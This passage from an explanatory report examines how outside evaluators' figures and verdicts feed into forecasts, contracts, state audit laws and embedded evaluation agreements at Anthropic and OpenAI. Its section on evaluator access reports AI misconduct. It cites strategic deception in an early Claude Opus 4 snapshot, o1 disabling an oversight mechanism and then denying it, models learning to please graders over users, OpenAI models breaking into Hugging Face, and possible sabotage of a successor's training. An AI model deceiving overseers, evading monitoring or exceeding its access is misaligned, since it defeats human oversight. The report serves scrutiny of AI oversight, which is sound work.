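In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from 27 hours to a working month, about 167 hours, takes 2.6 doublings. That would take 9.5 months at the new rate, until around September 2027, or 18.4 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, until around June 2028.

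| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 27 hours to a working month | 2.6 | 9.5 | 18.4 |
| True starting horizon 20% lower | 3.0 | 10.6 | 20.7 |
| True starting horizon half as long | 3.6 | 13.1 | 25.4 |
| From 27 hours to a working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22.4 | 43.5 |

If the true starting horizon is 20% below the published one, the forecast needs only 0.32 more doublings, which adds a little over a month at the faster rate. Using the wrong doubling time changes the forecast by nine months. An error of this size in the starting horizon therefore matters much less than an error in the doubling time, which is what forecasters tend to watch. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt compared a doubling time of 135 days that year with about 210 historically and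 concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster by this measure. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* treated METR's January revision as evidence for a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, even though its author expected the pace to slow.

The level matters more when it is measured poorly. In its note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered 3.6 doublings, more than the distance from 27 hours to a working month. The choice of target can matter even more. Someone who thinks automating research requires a horizon of a working year, not a month, would forecast it 13 months later, even at the faster rate.

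The formula also holds only if every doubling takes equally long. If the first took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. The past trend may not be a reliable guide either, because Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

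Because so much depends on the trend, the most useful check would be one that could overturn it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis hardly changed the doubling time, but he says METR may have had stronger people do the harder tasks, a bias that could overturn the trend. He has asked METR for the unpublished data needed to test this.

### Forecasts that an evaluator's number settles

Forecasters also use these figures to decide who was right. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November looks close to her median, but it was measured on the new tasks and may not be comparable with her forecast.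 Anyone who writes a forecasting question around a published number, or a contract that settles on a ranking, has to specify which version counts and what happens if the evaluator changes it or stops publishing it.

The AI Futures Project has graded parts of *AI 2027* using evaluators' figures. The scenario put China's best models about six months behind the American leader in 2026. In August, the project judged that about right because the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was around seven months.

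Forecasts based on these figures can go wrong. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the gap between open and closed models on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date seriously, because when he repeated the analysis on 18 of the company's benchmarks, the average gap had stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, Raschka's calculation from Artificial Analysis scores gave a gap of 93 days.

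### Whose decisions the figures inform

METR says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It also works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, has used METR's time-horizon graph to argue for stronger safeguards. Safety researchers use the graph to judge whether a model could plausibly carry out a dangerous task, and to plan their work for the coming months.

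A researcher who wrote one of the tasks in METR's suite, and is now less proud of it, argues that METR's graph has been more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's trend and called the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the graph had become a "load bearing institution" for the world's stock markets.

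The researcher's larger worry is that the trend could become self-fulfilling. Chipmakers treated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a schedule they had to keep, and AI companies might do the same with METR's trend line. A METR employee replied that if the graph's main effect were to speed up AI development, companies would be asking METR how to make their agents better, and leaked plans would mention targets such as a 16-hour horizon. An employee of a leading AI company added that developers want models that can do long tasks for reasons unrelated to METR's benchmark. Both employees have a stake in the question, but the critics have not identified an investment or a training run that would have gone differently without the graph. The graph's influence on forecasts is much better documented, because forecasters publish their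 inputs.

There is also a good case for everyone using the same figure. Naam rejects the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but he can say how far off he thinks they are because he could put the companies' internal results in the same unit. Otherwise he could have said only that AI seems less capable at work than on tests. But people can share a unit without getting all their measurements from one source. When companies report task lengths from their own work, people have new data to compare with METR's figure, which another chart of METR's data wouldn't provide.

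## Contracts, laws and company policies that need an outside verdict

Contracts and laws that depend on an outside evaluator's finding commit companies and legislatures to it before anyone knows what it will be. A forecaster, by contrast, can switch to another figure as soon as they lose confidence in METR's time horizon. These commitments fall into roughly three levels, according to how much the finding matters once it arrives.

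In a binding arrangement, the outside finding determines the outcome, such as whether a bet pays out or a license ends. In an advisory one, the decision-maker, such as a judge or a company's managers, has to consider the finding but can go against it. In a procedural one, the company meets its obligation by having an assessment done, whatever the assessor concludes.

Who chooses the evaluator also matters, as does what happens if no verdict comes. If a rule lets a company release a model unless an evaluator objects, the company can go ahead without a verdict. The same evaluator running the same test would have far more power if the rule required its approval, because withholding a verdict would then block the release.

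The clearest binding arrangements so far have been about money. Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of leading AI developers, and even there a company can release a model regardless of the auditor's findings.

### A panel to decide whether AGI had arrived

For six months, one of the largest commercial agreements in AI relied on a panel of experts to decide whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that, under OpenAI's long partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once somebody achieved AGI.

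The charter's definition is too loose to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before to define AGI instead as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. That is closer to a financial forecast than to a capability claim, so an accountant might be better placed than METR to judge it.

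OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, which is a good reason to bring in a third party. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made. Several things depended on the answer:

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | When it would end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
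| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud | At AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |

A panel verdict confirming AGI would end the revenue share whenever it came, but would affect the research rights only if it came by 2030. The announcement did not explain who would appoint the panel, what test it would apply or how long it could take. Only OpenAI could start the process, by declaring AGI. If it never did, or if the experts could not agree, the research rights would still expire on schedule, but the revenue share would have no announced end date, which would favor Microsoft.

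In February 2026 the two companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, the payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or a panel, and both Willison and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* concluded that the clause was gone.

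OpenAI gave greater predictability as a reason for the new terms. The companies have not said whether they ever chose a panel, so it is hard to know whether the arrangement failed or became inconvenient. But two well-advised companies with a great deal at stake ended up preferring a fixed date, 2030, to a panel's verdict, and nobody can dispute when a date has arrived.

### Bets that settle on a leaderboard

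Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, use outside verdicts more routinely. Polymarket, one of the largest, has run a series of contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. Under its 2025 rules, the best model was the one with the highest score on the text leaderboard of Arena, then called LMArena, at noon Eastern time on the settlement date.

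The rules also had to specify which score to use. Arena ranks models by users' votes, and voters tend to like long, heavily formatted answers. An adjustment called style control tries to remove that advantage, and it can change the order of closely matched models. Polymarket's contracts used the ranking without style control, so a contract that used the adjusted ranking could pay out on a different company, even with the same votes. If two companies tied, the one whose name came first alphabetically won, so Google would have beaten xAI.

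The verdict here is fully binding. Polymarket chose Arena as the evaluator, but Arena publishes its rankings for other reasons and has no obligation to the traders. The rules included a fallback clause in case the leaderboard was offline at noon, while the announced terms of the Microsoft agreement had none for a panel that could not decide.

These contracts work because traders accept an arbitrary definition of "best" before they bet. A safety regulator could write an equally precise rule, but one based on users' votes would not help it decide whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

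### Procurement and insurance

A customer or an insurer could also insist on an outside assessment, as some financial rules once required a credit rating. So far this is mainly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for health and defense. They also want governments to require the frontier companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Insurers have been asking regulators for permission to exclude such risks, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject those requests quickly.

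Purchasing rules could be stronger than most of the new laws. If a health service refused to buy any model without a satisfactory audit, a developer whose model failed or was never audited would lose the sale. The buyer could also name the auditors it trusted. Private contracts may already contain such terms, but few of these contracts are public.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had safety laws for the same companies. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had wanted compulsory audits in those laws too, but that the provision was dropped from both.

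The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's main section. These are companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement applies to each company from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later.

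That section mostly requires the company to publish and follow its own safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework.

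Suppose a company's framework treats a model as dangerous in biology if it scores above 80% on a test, and a new model scores 78%. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and applied the threshold. The audit duty does not require the auditor to rerun the test with better elicitation, which might raise the score to 85%, or to ask whether 60% would have been a wiser threshold. The auditor therefore judges the company's conduct and does not measure the model's capability.

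Elsewhere, the law requires companies to disclose their use of outside tests of the model itself. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When the company releases a model, it must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could apparently meet the summary requirement by reporting that none were involved.

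The company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models, but no agency licenses or lists auditors. The law also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but hardly any exist yet in this field.

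The auditor's report states whether the company substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law does not require the company to withdraw a model or delay the next one if the report is unfavorable.

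From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file and the fee paid. The statement covers matters such as the company's names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. A damning audit does not by itself make it unlawful to offer a model in the state.

The Illinois audit is therefore procedural, though a bad report could still have consequences. Failing to follow the framework breaks the law, so an auditor who documents such a failure gives the attorney general useful evidence for a case. The X Radio, reporting before the governor signed the bill, gave the maximum civil penalty as $3 million per violation. That is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and far less for the largest developers, which may worry more about publicity.

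A company that gets no verdict is in breach, because the audit section makes no exception for a year in which every qualified auditor is busy or declines the work. That could happen, because few organizations do this work now. The company has one possible alternative, which is to comply with a federal law instead if Illinois finds that the law requires equivalent or stricter audits.

### Designated verifiers in California and Connecticut

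California regulates the evaluators but lets developers ignore them. Its governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems against set criteria. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for granting the designation and procedures for revoking it, for example when an IVO misrepresents its findings or has a conflict of interest.

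An applicant has to list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The first choice of tests therefore lies with the IVO, although the agency can turn it down. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the outcome. (Other ways of funding IVOs might make them more independent.)

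The law expressly states that no developer has to hire an IVO. The incentive to hire one is that, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This makes the arrangement only weakly advisory, since the provision covers whether an audit was performed and does not mention what the auditor found. A plaintiff would presumably want to show the court a bad result, which would not exist if the company had never commissioned an audit.

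The second law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register. Other laws determine how much weight an auditor's verdict carries.

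SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A published time horizon or a FrontierMath score would not qualify, so the groups that maintain benchmarks may see little change. The firms most affected will be those that want to do compliance audits, including accountants, for whom AB 1405 has exemptions.

Illinois will require its first audits from January 2028. California's criteria for designating an IVO are due that same month, and its register does not have to open until a year later. The first Illinois audits will therefore probably take place before any state has much experience of deciding who is fit to do them. California directs its agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies prepared for similar rules elsewhere. This would save developers money, but both states could then accept the same flawed audit.

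Connecticut's legislature put a smaller program into a broad consumer protection bill, HB 5222. The bill lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five organizations for a pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reported that the pilot runs for four years and lets companies earn seals of approval.

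Participation is voluntary, and the IVOs assess products against safety standards set by the state, according to Fathom, a group that campaigns for this model. In Illinois, by contrast, the auditor applies the company's own framework. Only products that pass get the seal, but a company that does not take part, or whose assessor never reaches a conclusion, can still sell its product without it. Verification can also serve as evidence in civil cases, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, but it does not bind the court.

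### Bills that would go further

By October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues could list eight American laws and proposals on independent verification. One of them, in Virginia, only commissions a study of whether IVOs would be useful. The others compare as follows:

| Law or bill | Status | Is an assessment compulsory? | Who approves the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Nobody; the developer picks |
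| California SB 813 | Enacted | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No | The same agency, through a register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | No | Ohio attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Yes, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

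The two federal proposals combine compulsory audits, as in Illinois, with government approval of evaluators, as in California. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would require licensed IVOs to assess the largest developers every six months and verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks, which is harder than checking whether a company followed its own framework. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June, would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This might make evaluators more willing to publish unwelcome findings, but anyone harmed by a careless assessment would have little recourse. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

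Kalkar and colleagues also mention a draft bill that Anthropic floated to Congress. The bill would let the government act only if an outside evaluation found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" through biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This is a policy trigger, a rule under which a measured capability or an outside finding sets off a required action.

The case for such a rule is that it stops officials from blocking a model on a hunch. But evaluations of dangerous abilities often end inconclusively because testers ran out of time or could not see what they needed. Under this rule, an inconclusive evaluation has the same effect as a reassuring one, and the developer controls much of what testers see. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators in any such scheme should be able to formally report that the evidence is insufficient, so that a company gains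 nothing by withholding information.

Existing laws do not require any developer to undergo an audit before 2028. Legislatures may well pass audit laws in 2027, which Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The European code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers outside testing of the model itself, which Illinois leaves to the developer. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its chapter on safety and security, signatories with the most capable models commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to the company's own tests.

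The code allows two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it can show that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

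The developer chooses the evaluators and decides whether the risks are acceptable, so the duty is procedural. It is also partly advisory, because the results feed into a risk assessment that the company must be able to defend to the EU's AI Office. Unlike the audit section in Illinois, the code has a rule for a missing verdict. The rule is at least cautious, since a gap in the evidence counts against the model, but the company decides how much. Because so few evaluators can test frontier models, companies may find it easy to use the second exception in good faith.

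### The White House Accord

Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before any state requires it. The deadline, which Reuters reported on 3 December, implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The six companies also agreed to form internal safety teams by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

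An auditor who signs a contract in December will therefore agree to the work a month before the deadline for setting the minimum standards. That may not matter if the audits start later in 2027, but companies will choose their auditors, and probably negotiate the terms, without knowing what the auditors will have to check.

As reported, the commitment requires a company to have an auditor but attaches no consequences to what the auditor finds. A company that misses the date breaks a promise to the White House but does not break the law. The promise may still matter to companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation.

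### Who decides that a company has crossed its own threshold

The companies' own safety frameworks govern the decisions closest to a model's release. They contain policy triggers, which require the company to add safeguards before going further if a model reaches a stated level of ability, such as in helping someone build a biological weapon.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, an internal team usually first assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the company applies safeguards, and internal staff assess whether they work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. Developers "may engage" outsiders at either stage, but the Forum says outside assessments can complement internal processes and do not replace them.

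In most cases, the company sets the threshold, measures the model, and judges whether the model has crossed it. Under Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's policies, the company also largely decides whether to ask an outsider. When it does ask, the outsider's finding is usually advisory, as it was with OpenAI's gpt-oss. If no outsider reports, the company's own judgment stands and the release can go ahead.

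The Forum gives reasonable grounds for this. Internal teams know their systems best, few outside organizations can do the work securely, and their results are hard to compare without common technical standards. These are good reasons for companies to run most of the tests, but weaker reasons for a company to be the only judge of a close result, when it is most tempted to see a pass. The Forum suggests that outside replication helps most when a result is surprising or falls near a threshold, such as when a developer reports that a model is narrowly below the line for autonomous AI research. But an outsider usually learns that a result was close only if the company chooses to disclose it.

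The new laws could lead companies to make vaguer promises about outside testing. Illinois, like California before it, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Skipping an outside test would break the law if a company's framework promised one before every major release, but would be hard to fault if the framework promised tests only "as appropriate". An auditor checking the vaguer promise in 2028 would have little to report.

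## What evaluators are allowed to see and publish

An outside evaluation can be no better than the evidence it is based on, and for an unreleased model the company holds nearly all of that evidence. The company decides what evaluators may see and often which parts they may publish. During 2026 the largest developers gave a few evaluators much more access to their internal work, but the evaluators could share only some of what they saw.

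### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator uses a released model as any customer could. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no company. Public access is enough to show that a product can do a certain task, or that it beats a rival under the same conditions. It doesn't show what the model would do without its safety restrictions, or what a stronger, unreleased model can do. The results also come too late to affect the decision to release.

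Testing an early version of a model lets the evaluator warn the company before launch, but the company may change the model after the test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in May 2025 Apollo found more strategic deception in an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 than in any frontier model it had studied before. Because that finding is about the snapshot, somebody has to test the final version before claiming that the released model behaves the same way or that the company has fixed the problem. In April 2026, Apollo compared a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5 with earlier checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which is a better basis for a claim about the released model.

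Reading a model's written reasoning helps evaluators explain its behavior. In one of Apollo's 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1 disabled a mechanism meant to oversee it and then denied having done so. Apollo could not read o1's reasoning, so it asked the model for a summary, but OpenAI warned in the system card that nobody could tell whether such summaries were faithful. Apollo could therefore say what o1 did but not why. When evaluators can read the reasoning, a plan to deceive is strong evidence of scheming, but finding no such plan is weaker evidence of honesty, because a model may not write down everything that influences it. Some evaluators also study the numerical activity inside the network, which might reveal what the written reasoning leaves out.

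Training records show where a behavior came from. They include checkpoints, training data and logs of the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo found that as this stage went on, models could come to favor the preferences of whatever was grading them over users' instructions. Testing only the finished model could not have shown that trend. But records from one training run reveal little about the company's other runs, and they don't show whether anyone at the company noticed a problem and acted on it.

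Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. For example, they may depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model. To check such procedures, an evaluator needs access to staff and internal documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. All of these are the company's account of itself, so an evaluator would still need the logs to confirm that the monitoring ran all year.

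An evaluator with one level of access doesn't always have the levels below it. The outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss read detailed internal methods but ran no experiments, while a tester with early access to a model may never speak to anyone who trained it. Saying that an evaluator had access therefore means little without specifying what they had access to.

### From the o3 test to months on site

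METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 is dated 16 April 2025, when outside evaluators mostly tested models briefly, just before launch. Short tests leave little time for elicitation, so a model's failures on them are weak evidence of what it can't do.

Apollo objects to testing models at the end of development because the worst risks may arise earlier. Companies use new models internally, often long before customers get them, and a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training during that time. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, since it happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants the work that embedding evaluators would bring it, but its point about timing still holds.

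Access widened in steps after o3. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in its public report but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts as reprinted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In October, METR announced in its *Updates* that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had at Anthropic in March.

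The longest of these engagements was METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It included work that would have been impossible in a test like the one of o3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also read a private version of Anthropic's own risk report, which it assessed separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

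### The 2026 agreements side by side

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each assessor an agreed scope and the right to publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Agreement | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish |
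|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Employee-like access to internal tools and systems | Its own risk assessments; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with limits on confidential evidence and staff statements |
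| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, logs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and safety documents | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

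Anthropic is starting by giving evaluators broad access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) confirms that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also in early discussions with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

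OpenAI begins with a question and grants the access it thinks is needed to answer it. The advantages are that the four organizations cover different ground and each will have a definite claim to test. But an investigator who finds something odd outside the agreed scope has to ask permission to investigate it. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the one training run. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so OpenAI will at least face some embarrassment if it refuses.

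Transluce says openly that its access differs from what Sam Altman pledged in September, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx said interviews with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access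 to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement shows most clearly how publishing rules can make access less useful. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert alignment or controls, either their own or their successors'. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One report will cover training, and the other will cover the remaining three questions.

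Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish information based on them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can report the gap if it finds it in the monitoring records. If those records are outside its scope, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report, but it can't publish what the engineer said, so readers wouldn't know whether the missing information was serious.

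There is a fair reason for such a rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a report that presented office talk as fact would be unfair to the company and unhelpful to readers. Apollo could avoid most of these problems by labeling a claim as one employee's unconfirmed account, as a journalist would, but these terms don't allow it.

OpenAI keeps a list of employees pre-approved to speak with Apollo. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This is not much help to a worried employee, because the company would learn who wanted to talk.

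### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees at OpenAI had a recent reason to be careful. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

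The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face accident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in.

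Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an investigator can still share information that company policy forbids them to share, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI did not say what information it meant, and Korbak said it gave him no further details. So outsiders can't tell whether anything confidential reached METR without permission, whether METR needed it for the investigation, or whether all three researchers had done the same thing.

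The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach, because employees who can't tell what counts as a breach will probably also avoid saying things that are allowed. The list of approved staff in Apollo's agreement might help the people on it, who can now show that they had permission to talk, but it doesn't help anyone else.

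### The Forum's minimum conditions and AEF-1

On 18 September, before either company had announced these terms, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter that sets five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. Neither company's arrangements meet all five.

The letter begins by saying that independent evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. METR took no payment for its investigation at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although funding and personal ties can compromise independence in other ways. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz welcomes its help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

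Companies should also embed several organizations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ. OpenAI does better here, with four assessors. Anthropic has named three and is talking to others. Unless another evaluator gets access as deep as METR's, there may be only one well-informed outsider on many questions.

The letter would allow only a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce's agreement is looser, because OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. The agreement departs further from the letter by banning Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and if it finds something alarming, it cannot tell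 the public. The agreement comes closer to the letter's demand for unfiltered communication with company boards, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints to it directly.

The letter also asks for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Even an evaluator that takes no fee can lose its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its own question with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has there. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and so far no law gives METR a similar right to stay. Revoking METR's access would break a public promise. That gives METR some protection, but it depends on how much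 Anthropic cares about its reputation at the time.

The last condition is that evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that METR's staff can use internal tools almost on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment team, which is the comparison the Forum asks for. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of this condition.

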